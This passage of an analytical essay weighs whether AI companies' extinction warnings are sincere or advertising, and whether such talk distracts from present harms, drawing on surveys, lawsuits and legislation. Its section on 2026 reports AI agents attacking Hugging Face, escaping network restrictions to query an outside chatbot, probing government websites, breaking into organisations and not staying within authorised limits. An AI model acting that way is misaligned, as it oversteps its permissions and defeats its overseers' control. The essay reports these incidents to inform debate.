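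OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Between these releases, an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, said he had rebuilt GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but he changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. OpenAI also had outside researchers study the model. People rated the credibility of its text 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next-largest version, and one team showed that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and others had already released larger models.

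The caution looks excessive in hindsight, but the slow release was meant to prevent misuse, so the lack of misuse doesn't prove it was pointless. If OpenAI had wanted only publicity, it could have stopped in February. The nine months of follow-up suggest that its staff were genuinely worried, and probably also pleased by the attention.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the pause letter two months earlier, it didn't ask anyone to stop anything. The leaders of the biggest AI companies had not supported the pause letter, but Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed this statement. Signing didn't commit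 them to anything, which is a fair reason to be suspicious of them.

Dylan Baker, an engineer at Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Emily Bender compared the signatories to villains in the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, who invent a monster to hide what they are doing, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Alex Kantrowitz, a technology journalist, pointed out that the Center's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times recalled in *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) that social media companies had once asked for regulation and then took part when governments wrote the laws.

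These suspicions are reasonable for Altman, but most of the people at the top of the list were not in his position. Of the first 50 signatories, 21 are listed with a job at a technology company. The others include Alan Robock, a climate scientist, Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, and Laurence Tribe, a retired Harvard law professor, none of whom has an obvious interest in making OpenAI look powerful. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google that spring to speak freely. Some professors do own shares, advise companies or raise money for research on AI safety, so some signatories outside the industry may also have had something to gain. But advertising can at most explain why the executives signed.

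The advertising claim also doesn't explain why some executives didn't sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders from Meta had signed the statement, although Meta was also building large language models and, if the claim is right, could have had the same free advertising.

Douglas Rushkoff, who writes about media and technology, compared the signatories to a man outside a bar who shouts "hold me back!" because he wants everyone to think he would win the fight. He called this bluffing, yet when Popular Science asked him for a summary, he replied, "They mean well. Most of them." If the signatories believe their own warnings, they aren't bluffing, even if they turn out to be wrong.

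### A dangerous model at a premium price

Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. Seven years later, on 7 April 2026, his own company, Anthropic, presented Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, which it considered dangerous because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations access so that they could repair important software first. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the initial partners.

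The partners were also customers. Anthropic set a price of $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Some of the richest companies in the world could therefore buy something that their smaller competitors could not, much as luxury brands use waiting lists to limit who can buy an expensive handbag. Anthropic also published a 244-page document describing the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published such a document for a model it wasn't putting on the market.

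Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had confidentially filed for a share offering just over a week before. A cynic would say that Anthropic stopped treating such models as too dangerous to release when it needed the revenue. Its defenders can answer that the partners had used the two months to repair flaws, and that the company still restricted one version. The timing fits either account.

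A more useful question is whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Outsiders can check such a claim because the makers have to repair the flaws. In July Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos 5 was one of three models that had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The admission was embarrassing, and it supports the company's warning about hacking but not warnings about extinction.

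### Two replies to Coxon

Serazio (2026) responds to Coxon's denial in the Fortune article *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks can be real but argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", because companies that hope to be worth a trillion dollars need people to think they own the most powerful technology in history. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he jokes. He thinks Coxon and Amodei are helping to sell AI, "intentional or not", so he is defending the weak version of the argument.

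Serazio's own research seems to count against his claim. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. Companies pay to tell viewers that AI can organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or help with a eulogy. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, at least a hint of it would probably appear in the commercials. He could reply that the commercials are for the public and the warnings impress investors. That is plausible, but his joke about emails is about people who use AI at work, who are also the audience for the commercials.

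Seymour's title in Jacobin sounds like the strong version, but he writes that he doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon or of Evan Hubinger, who backed Coxon's warning. He explains why people go on building something they fear by saying, "The risk is the justification." On this reasoning, careless companies will develop the technology if careful ones don't, so a fear that ought to stop the work becomes a reason to hurry. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises his essay as saying that AI becomes both a threat to our existence and something we must develop as fast as possible. Seymour's account explains better than Merchant's how companies could benefit without anyone lying, though if the people giving the warnings believe them, the warnings are an odd kind of advertising.

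Seymour also makes the familiar objection that a language model has no goals of its own. If he is right, the warnings are mistaken, but that wouldn't make them advertising, since people can be wrong about machines without a financial motive.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that AI companies are in the wrong whether or not they believe their own warnings. He imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this as long as less cautious carmakers exist. He calls such announcements "doom trolling". Companies that believe their warnings must stop building, he says, and those that don't are cynically frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

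The comparison leaves out the reasoning that Seymour describes. Fewer people would be burned if Ford stopped selling a dangerous truck, but Anthropic's staff think that if their company closed, a competitor would build the same AI, perhaps with less care. It is suspiciously convenient to believe that running a very valuable company is the best way to protect the world, but people often hold convenient beliefs sincerely.

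A reader of Newport's blog pointed out that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew about the risks of their product and kept selling it. Continuing to sell a product therefore doesn't prove that a company disbelieves the warnings about it. But those companies worked hard to hide the danger, which is a problem for the theory that warnings work as advertising. Either fear is unusually good for sales in AI, or some of the people who warn about the danger mean what they say.

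### Would an advertiser say this?

The warnings are also older than the companies. Philip Ball, who is very critical of the warnings, notes in *Prospect* that Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and that Stephen Hawking regularly made similar prophecies. Neither man was selling a chatbot, and OpenAI was not founded until 2015.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) defends Elon Musk in a similar way. Critics had accused him of warning about AI to win the technical race, and the survey answers that, two years before anyone made that accusation, he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial. This is a weak defence, because rich people can donate to improve their reputations. Seymour adds that fear of AI was one reason for founding OpenAI. So the companies did not invent the warnings to sell products, but their founders may have found an existing fear useful when raising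 money and hiring staff.

The best reply comes from Kantrowitz, who had been suspicious of the 2023 statement. In September 2026 he argued in his newsletter, Big Technology, that the warnings lead politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when AI companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," he wrote. He thinks speaking out is good marketing for the whistleblowers themselves, who can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, although this doesn't make their warnings false. According to NDTV, Coxon left before his equity in Anthropic had vested, so his departure would also have cost him money.

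Kantrowitz shows that the warnings are risky for the companies, but they could still be advertising, since plenty of advertising fails. The companies might also welcome some regulation. Jones suspects them of "regulatory capture", in which a large company supports rules that it can afford to follow but its smaller rivals can't.

Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* suggests another benefit. Most of the insiders who predict doom keep working on AI, and according to the essay, they want the public to accept AI as inevitable and to discuss how to build it rather than whether to. This description fits people who fear AI and stay in their jobs well, but it doesn't fit Coxon, who resigned, or anyone who asks governments to stop development.

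### What the companies gave up in 2026

A company can easily issue warnings it doesn't believe, so it makes sense to look for actions it would find too expensive unless it believed them. OpenAI took several such actions after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its newest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

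On 20 September, during another training run, an agent got past the network restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. According to the Press Trust of India, it then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

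These decisions are hard to explain as advertising, because a company courting investors doesn't lightly cancel its next flagship product. But they are better evidence that OpenAI feared another break-in than that it feared extinction. Companies withdraw products over much smaller dangers than extinction, as carmakers do when they recall cars with faulty brakes. OpenAI evidently didn't expect the pauses to scare investors away. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March.

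Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Its staff could argue that pausing alone would let a less careful developer take the lead. Still, a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic exempted itself in that case. It did, however, pause some of its riskier training for several weeks in August.

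On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators regardless of what other companies did, and Altman promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. The commitment carries some risk for a company, because evaluators may find things it would prefer to hide. But it is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, which Amodei left to coordination across the industry.

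Lobbying also shows whether companies act on their warnings. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. This was a fairly safe request, since President Trump dismissed the idea of AI guardrails within days. Companies reveal more when they respond to actual bills. In June 2023, three weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk" under the AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic harm from the largest models, and argued for federal rules instead. Anthropic told the governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

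OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 counts against both theories. A company that wanted costly rules to keep out small competitors should have supported the bill, and so should a company that was very worried about catastrophe.

The table compares what one would expect if company leaders warned only to advertise, only because they believed it, or for both reasons.

| Evidence | Advertising | Sincere belief | Both | What happened |
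|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who warns | People with something to sell | People with and without a stake | People with and without a stake | Company heads, but also climate scientists and retired professors |
| First warnings | After there were products | Before there were products | Before, with companies repeating them later | Before OpenAI existed |
| Costly acts | None | Long pauses, even if rivals continue | Short pauses, mostly after scandals | Temporary pauses and a shelved model; a dropped pause pledge |
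| Binding laws | Support only for laws that hurt rivals more | Support | Support for some, opposition to others | OpenAI opposed SB 1047; Anthropic cautiously backed it |

Advertising alone explains the evidence worst, because it can't account for the early warnings or the shelved model. Sincere belief alone doesn't easily explain the dropped pledge or OpenAI's lobbying, unless we also assume that each company trusts itself more than its competitors. A mixture of motives fits best, but it deserves less credit than the table suggests, because it could fit almost any evidence. A more telling case would be a company holding back a profitable model for a year, without any recent scandal, while its competitors sold theirs. Mythos came closest, but Anthropic held it back for only two months and had paying partners throughout.

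### Trusting a roofer

Suppose a roofer tells you that your roof is about to collapse and offers to replace it. He wants the work, but the beams may still be rotten. If you conclude that the roof is sound because he would profit from replacing it, you commit the genetic fallacy, which means accepting or rejecting a claim because of its source. Critics commit it if they conclude that AI can't be dangerous because the people who warn about it have shares to sell.

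It is perfectly reasonable to trust the roofer less, however. Say that you initially put the chance of a dangerous roof at 5 percent. The effect of a warning depends on how much more often the speaker would give it if the roof really were dangerous. With some invented figures, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Who warns you | Warns if the roof is dangerous | Warns if the roof is sound | Your new estimate |
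|---|---|---|---|
| A surveyor with nothing to sell | 80% of the time | 10% of the time | About 30% |
| A roofer who wants the job | 90% | 45% | About 10% |
| A roofer who says it to everyone | 100% | 100% | 5% |

The roofer's interest makes his warning less informative, and in the worst case you learn nothing from it. But your estimate never falls below 5 percent, because a warning he would have given anyway is not evidence that the roof is sound. So discounting the warnings should mean giving less weight to the speaker's word, not treating the warnings as false.

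This discount applies only to claims that readers must take on trust. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is a personal judgement, so it matters that he works for Anthropic. But anyone can examine the argument about instrumental goals, and outside investigators have read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's share price doesn't affect whether the argument is valid or what the transcripts contain.

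People who give up work because they think it is dangerous deserve more trust when they warn about it than people who stand to profit from it. Hinton and Coxon, who left their jobs, are therefore better witnesses than Altman, even if leaving also made them famous. The critics have interests too, since Bender and Alex Hanna sell a book that calls AI a con. An executive who tells investors before a share offering that his company has the risks under control has at least as much to gain as one who says AI might kill us.

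## The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

According to the distraction argument, warnings about extinction do damage by drawing attention away from more urgent harms that AI is already causing, even if the warnings are sincere and well argued. Unlike a prediction about superintelligence, this argument concerns things that one could count today, such as hours of hearings, research grants and newspaper articles, but people on both sides have mostly argued without counting them.

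### Who gets distracted, and from what

The argument spread in June 2023, shortly after the heads of the largest AI companies had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* criticises the editorial and quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the journal's main worries were that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

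Alex Hanna and Emily Bender explained more fully how the distraction might work in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The print edition was titled "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". In their account, company laboratories and academics with industry funding publish papers that exaggerate what models can do, and people who fear extinction cite those papers. Regulators then turn to imaginary scenarios while companies make only "toothless" voluntary promises, like those they made to President Biden in the summer of 2023. Meanwhile, Hanna and Bender say, AI contributes to discrimination in housing and health care, and workers managed by software lose wages they are owed.

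In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Belshaw quotes Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, as objecting that arguments about extinction imply that we should wait until "the people who are most privileged now" are under threat before we consider a risk big enough to care about. This is partly a complaint about fairness, and it would have some force even if talk of extinction didn't reduce the time officials spent on low-wage workers. The obvious reply is that extinction would kill low-wage workers too.

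In 2026, Bender made the distraction sound deliberate. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that companies are saying "look over here" so that people will ignore environmental destruction and exploited labour. Showing that the distraction is deliberate would require evidence about commercial motives, which are mixed, but talk of extinction could distract people without anyone intending it to.

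Timnit Gebru returned to the argument in several interviews that autumn, around the time she won a Right Livelihood Award. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei market their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". She accuses them of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports that she told CNN that rivalry with China draws attention away from discrimination and opaque decisions. In November, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she and Duran (2026) discussed the environmental damage from data centres, which she considers largely unnecessary.

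These critics worry that talk of extinction distracts several audiences. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Blake Richards and colleagues, names three of them: regulators, the public and AI researchers. It is also one of the few statements of the argument to explain how the distraction would happen. It argues that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a whole society can end up focused on one thing.

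People have limited attention, but talk of extinction doesn't necessarily draw it away from present harms. Someone who reads an article about extinction might otherwise have read about a present harm, such as a wrongful arrest, or about something unrelated, such as football.

### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the institute behind the pause letter, turned such statements into a formal argument so that they could test it:

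1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy and argue for self-regulation.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their proposed laws on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

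Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. For each supposed effect of such talk, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

By the count they use, funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. They see no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the investors and the people worried about extinction. The timing supports this explanation, since ChatGPT came out months before the pause letter. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

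Executives are prominent too, but they have also dominated policy discussions about tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that executives owe their influence to money and power. This seems right but incomplete, because an executive who is included in a discussion because of his money can still use talk of extinction to set the agenda.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies steer the conversation towards the future at all. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in February 2024, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take the complaint as a sign that OpenAI would rather restrict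 discussion of all harms than exploit fear of one. But a company can talk about a distant superintelligence while keeping quiet about specific faults in its products, and Gebru accuses the companies of doing this.

As for the fourth effect, the laws that politicians actually passed are better evidence than their speeches, and they fit the argument poorly.

Even if all four effects were real, the second step could fail, because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. Concern about a large risk can make people look harder at smaller ones. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that there may be trade-offs. For example, removing bigoted text from a model's training data might reduce discrimination but do little to stop a future system from escaping human control.

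Under their reconstruction, critics also have to prove more than they need to. It combines four effects, although any one of them would be enough if it took time or money away from work on present harms. Much of their case is that nobody has shown that talk of extinction causes these effects, which leaves the distraction argument unproven but doesn't show that no distraction takes place.

### What 10,800 people thought after reading the headlines

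The best evidence comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments, which they ran between February and June 2024:

- Study 1 had 3,000 participants in the United States.
- Study 2 had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.
- Study 3 had 4,800 in the United States.

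They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and political views. Nobody could take part twice. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

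Participants then rated statements about extinction-type risks, present harms and benefits. They judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. Not every study included every question.

The alarming headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1, and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

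| Question about present harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

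A P-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment matters because researchers who test many hypotheses will get some striking results by luck, and these two researchers had registered 69 in advance. Only one of the seven changes is clear by the usual threshold of 0.05. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing present harms.

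The exception, and the only sign of distraction in the table, is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly misses the threshold. The question is important because someone who thinks that discrimination matters less may be less willing to do anything about it. But the larger Study 3 found a small rise. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as big as the one in Study 2. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated only one randomly chosen statement per category. Either difference could have contributed to the conflicting results.

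The article's title is therefore slightly stronger than its results support. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more cautiously that they do not find "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Participants in every group also thought that present harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them, but they rated the potential impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

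Reading five short texts is only a rough substitute for following months of news, and a paid survey panel may not represent the whole public. A bigger limitation is that ratings don't make participants choose between risks. A participant can give every risk a ten, but nobody can spend the same evening campaigning against both facial recognition and superintelligence. The researchers also asked people to rank the risks and to support a petition for responsible AI, which are closer to real choices, but the article focuses on the ratings.

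Some readers have overstated the study's findings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the study "rather definitive" and claims that reading about extinction clearly increases concern about present harms. Only the result for capability in Study 1 is good evidence of such an increase.

Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to engage the public in AI governance, write that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation. They found that concern rose when messages dealt with nearer problems, such as jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, their findings should worry campaigners who rely on extinction warnings more than critics who fear that such warnings distract from present harms. But they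 were writing in November 2025, before Jacob Coxon's warning reached such a large audience.

### Hearings, grants and headlines

Even a perfect survey of the public could not show what happens inside institutions. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds six hearings on AI in one year, all about present harms. The next year, after a wave of warnings, it holds twelve, six on superintelligence and six on present harms. Critics could complain that present harms now get only half of the committee's attention, while their opponents could reply that the number of hearings on present harms has not fallen.

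If the committee had been limited to six slots, extinction would have taken three hearings away from present harms, even if every voter had become more worried about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction, noting that the Zurich result counts against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

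Swoboda and colleagues rely on indicators that Grunewald collected in 2023 for one of the first attempts to check the argument against data on policy, public interest and money.

The policy evidence was mixed. Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since climate summits also concentrate on global warming rather than air pollution or habitat loss. Still, the summit had limited time and gave most of it to extinction and related dangers.

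Google searches showed little sign of distraction. Interest in "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" grew after the warnings of spring 2023. Grunewald also tried to separate the effect of the warnings from that of general interest in AI, and estimated that more interest in extinction went with more searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, but with fewer searches for copyright. The estimate is rough, because other events could have affected all of these searches, and most people who look up copyright aren't thinking about AI.

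Funders also kept supporting work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years. In August 2023 it gave another $1.1 million over two years, which raised its annual support from about $330,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced they would spend more than $200 million on efforts focused on present harms.

These figures rule out a sudden collapse in support for the critics' work, but not much more. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 decisions may have been under way before the warnings. No one can know what DAIR would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. The figures also stop in 2023, before the much bigger wave of warnings in 2026.

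For press coverage, the recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. In September 2026, NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) interviewed Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton about Coxon's resignation. Dekeyser said there was "a little bit of a danger" in discussing speculative future risks instead of what AI is already doing. When the presenter asked what those present harms were, he described data centres that leave people without clean water or push up their bills. Coxon's warning had given Dekeyser a national audience for present harms, but the presenter's next question was about bioweapons.

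Counting articles about wrongful arrests, data workers and chatbots' effects on mental health in the months before and after Coxon's post would provide better evidence than anecdotes. A fall would support the critics, provided that coverage of unrelated subjects had not fallen by as much. Until someone does this, nobody should be very confident about whether the post drew press coverage away from present harms.

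### What lawmakers did

Legislation is easier to examine, because the texts are public. The table classifies six prominent measures by the harms they address.

| Measure | Present harms | Catastrophic risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI (2023) | Bias, fraud, disinformation, job losses | Safety-test reports on the most powerful models | President Trump revoked it in 2025 |
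| European Union's AI Act (2024) | Banned practices, and duties for uses such as hiring and policing | Extra duties for makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Became law |
| California's deepfake bills (2024) | Fake election material and sexual images | None | Governor Newsom signed them |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | None directly | Catastrophic harm from the largest models | Newsom vetoed it |
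| US Take It Down Act (2025) | Intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones | None | Became law |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | None directly | Published safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers | Became law |

This record is hard to reconcile with the claim that talk of extinction has captured lawmakers' attention. In 2024 Gavin Newsom signed several bills about present harms and vetoed SB 1047, which was about catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues point out that he vetoed it partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models, which could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed the milder SB 53. The US Congress also passed the Take It Down Act, which addresses a present harm, two years after the extinction statement.

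Some legislators have adopted the critics' argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. But the Lords added that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

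However, lawmakers have given some present harms more attention than others. Politicians of any party can easily oppose fake sexual images and election deepfakes, but none of the six measures does much for the pay or conditions of people who label data or filter abusive content for AI companies. Talk of extinction may have nothing to do with this, since lawmakers have often neglected badly paid workers in other countries even when superintelligence was not under discussion. Knowing what a law covers also tells us little about how well it is enforced.

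Critics can point to more recent examples of politicians spending time on extinction. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI", with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute among the speakers. Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, to criticising it. Sanders has campaigned for workers for decades, so Bender and Hanna had reason to be disappointed, but one panel doesn't show that he has done less for workers since.

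Gebru has a different complaint about Sanders. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, she says that politicians rely on company press releases instead of consulting expert mathematicians, and that the time between a technical announcement and a Sanders bill keeps shrinking. She thinks this haste produces badly drafted laws. She may be right, but the problem she describes is poor advice, which would also produce bad laws about present harms.

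### Rivals or allies?

Reducing AI's present harms may also reduce existential threats. Shiri Dori-Hacohen and her co-authors argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that these harms can worsen such threats. For example, a society full of machine-made falsehoods might respond worse to a pandemic. Brauner and Chan similarly argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* magazine, that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

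Some policies would address both present harms and extinction risk. If developers had to disclose their training data, a novelist could check whether a company had used her books, and a biosecurity expert could check whether a model had been trained on papers about dangerous viruses. Other policies would address only one. A rule that applied only to the largest models, for example, would not prevent wrongful arrests caused by small facial recognition programs.

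Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who had accused the pause letter's supporters of diverting attention from present harms, later changed his mind. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him as writing, when the Zurich study appeared, that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He said the study wasn't what persuaded him, since he had given up the argument more than a year earlier. He also thought the argument had been wrong about the advocacy groups that influence policy. Since Biden's executive order, he wrote, the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

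This is one expert's impression, without figures, but it carries weight because he was giving up a position of his own. Not everyone thinks the two coalitions help each other. The post that quotes Narayanan claims that concerns about AI ethics have made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration that officials won't listen to warnings of extinction. The post offers no more evidence for this than most critics offer for the opposite claim, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

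### Who can use the argument

AI companies can use the distraction argument too. In 2023 Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that speculative, "somewhat futuristic predictions" should not crowd out nearer problems. Meta had an interest in avoiding strict rules for its own models.

Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, has compared the part of the AI industry that calls extinction risks fake to tobacco firms that denied the link with lung cancer and oil firms that misled people about global warming. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) reports that he put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three.

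His comparison is a problem for anyone who thinks the whole industry is predicting doom, but less of a problem for Gebru. She can reply that some companies frighten people and others reassure them, but that both kinds would rather not answer for what their products do now. A company like Meta finds her argument convenient, but that doesn't refute it, just as warnings of extinction aren't false because they may help to sell shares. Tobacco firms also had decades of medical evidence against them, whereas Turner's one in three is his own estimate of the chance of something that has never happened.

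The critics face a harder problem when they call talk of extinction a distraction, because they are assuming that extinction matters less than present harms. People who think the danger is imaginary will agree, but anyone who believes Turner's figure will think extinction deserves more attention than wrongful arrests, terrible as they are. The distraction argument therefore can't show that the warnings are wrong. Critics first have to establish that the risk is very small, or that talking about it does nothing to reduce it.

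The broad claim that talk of extinction makes the public or lawmakers forget about present harms has little support. But extinction probably does displace other subjects at some summits, hearings and radio interviews, as it did at the British summit. These events have a fixed length, and whoever chooses the subject also largely decides which experts to invite and which remedies they will discuss. Nobody has measured how often extinction displaces other subjects, or whether present harms get more time elsewhere to compensate.

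Some critics make demands that don't depend on whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take AI's short-term and long-term risks seriously, but want the debate to concentrate on accountability rather than AGI. Gebru similarly demands that companies face liability under existing laws. A prosecutor can bring a discrimination case against the maker of a hiring program without first deciding whether AI will cause human extinction.

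## The claim that longtermist ideology drives the warnings

Anyone who asks whether extinction deserves more attention than wrongful arrests has to decide how much people who don't exist yet should count. Many critics think those who warn about AI have answered that question badly. In their reply to the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their colleagues called longtermism a dangerous ideology. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, then wrote a paper that traces longtermism and the race to build AGI back to eugenics.

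### Why longtermists care so much about extinction

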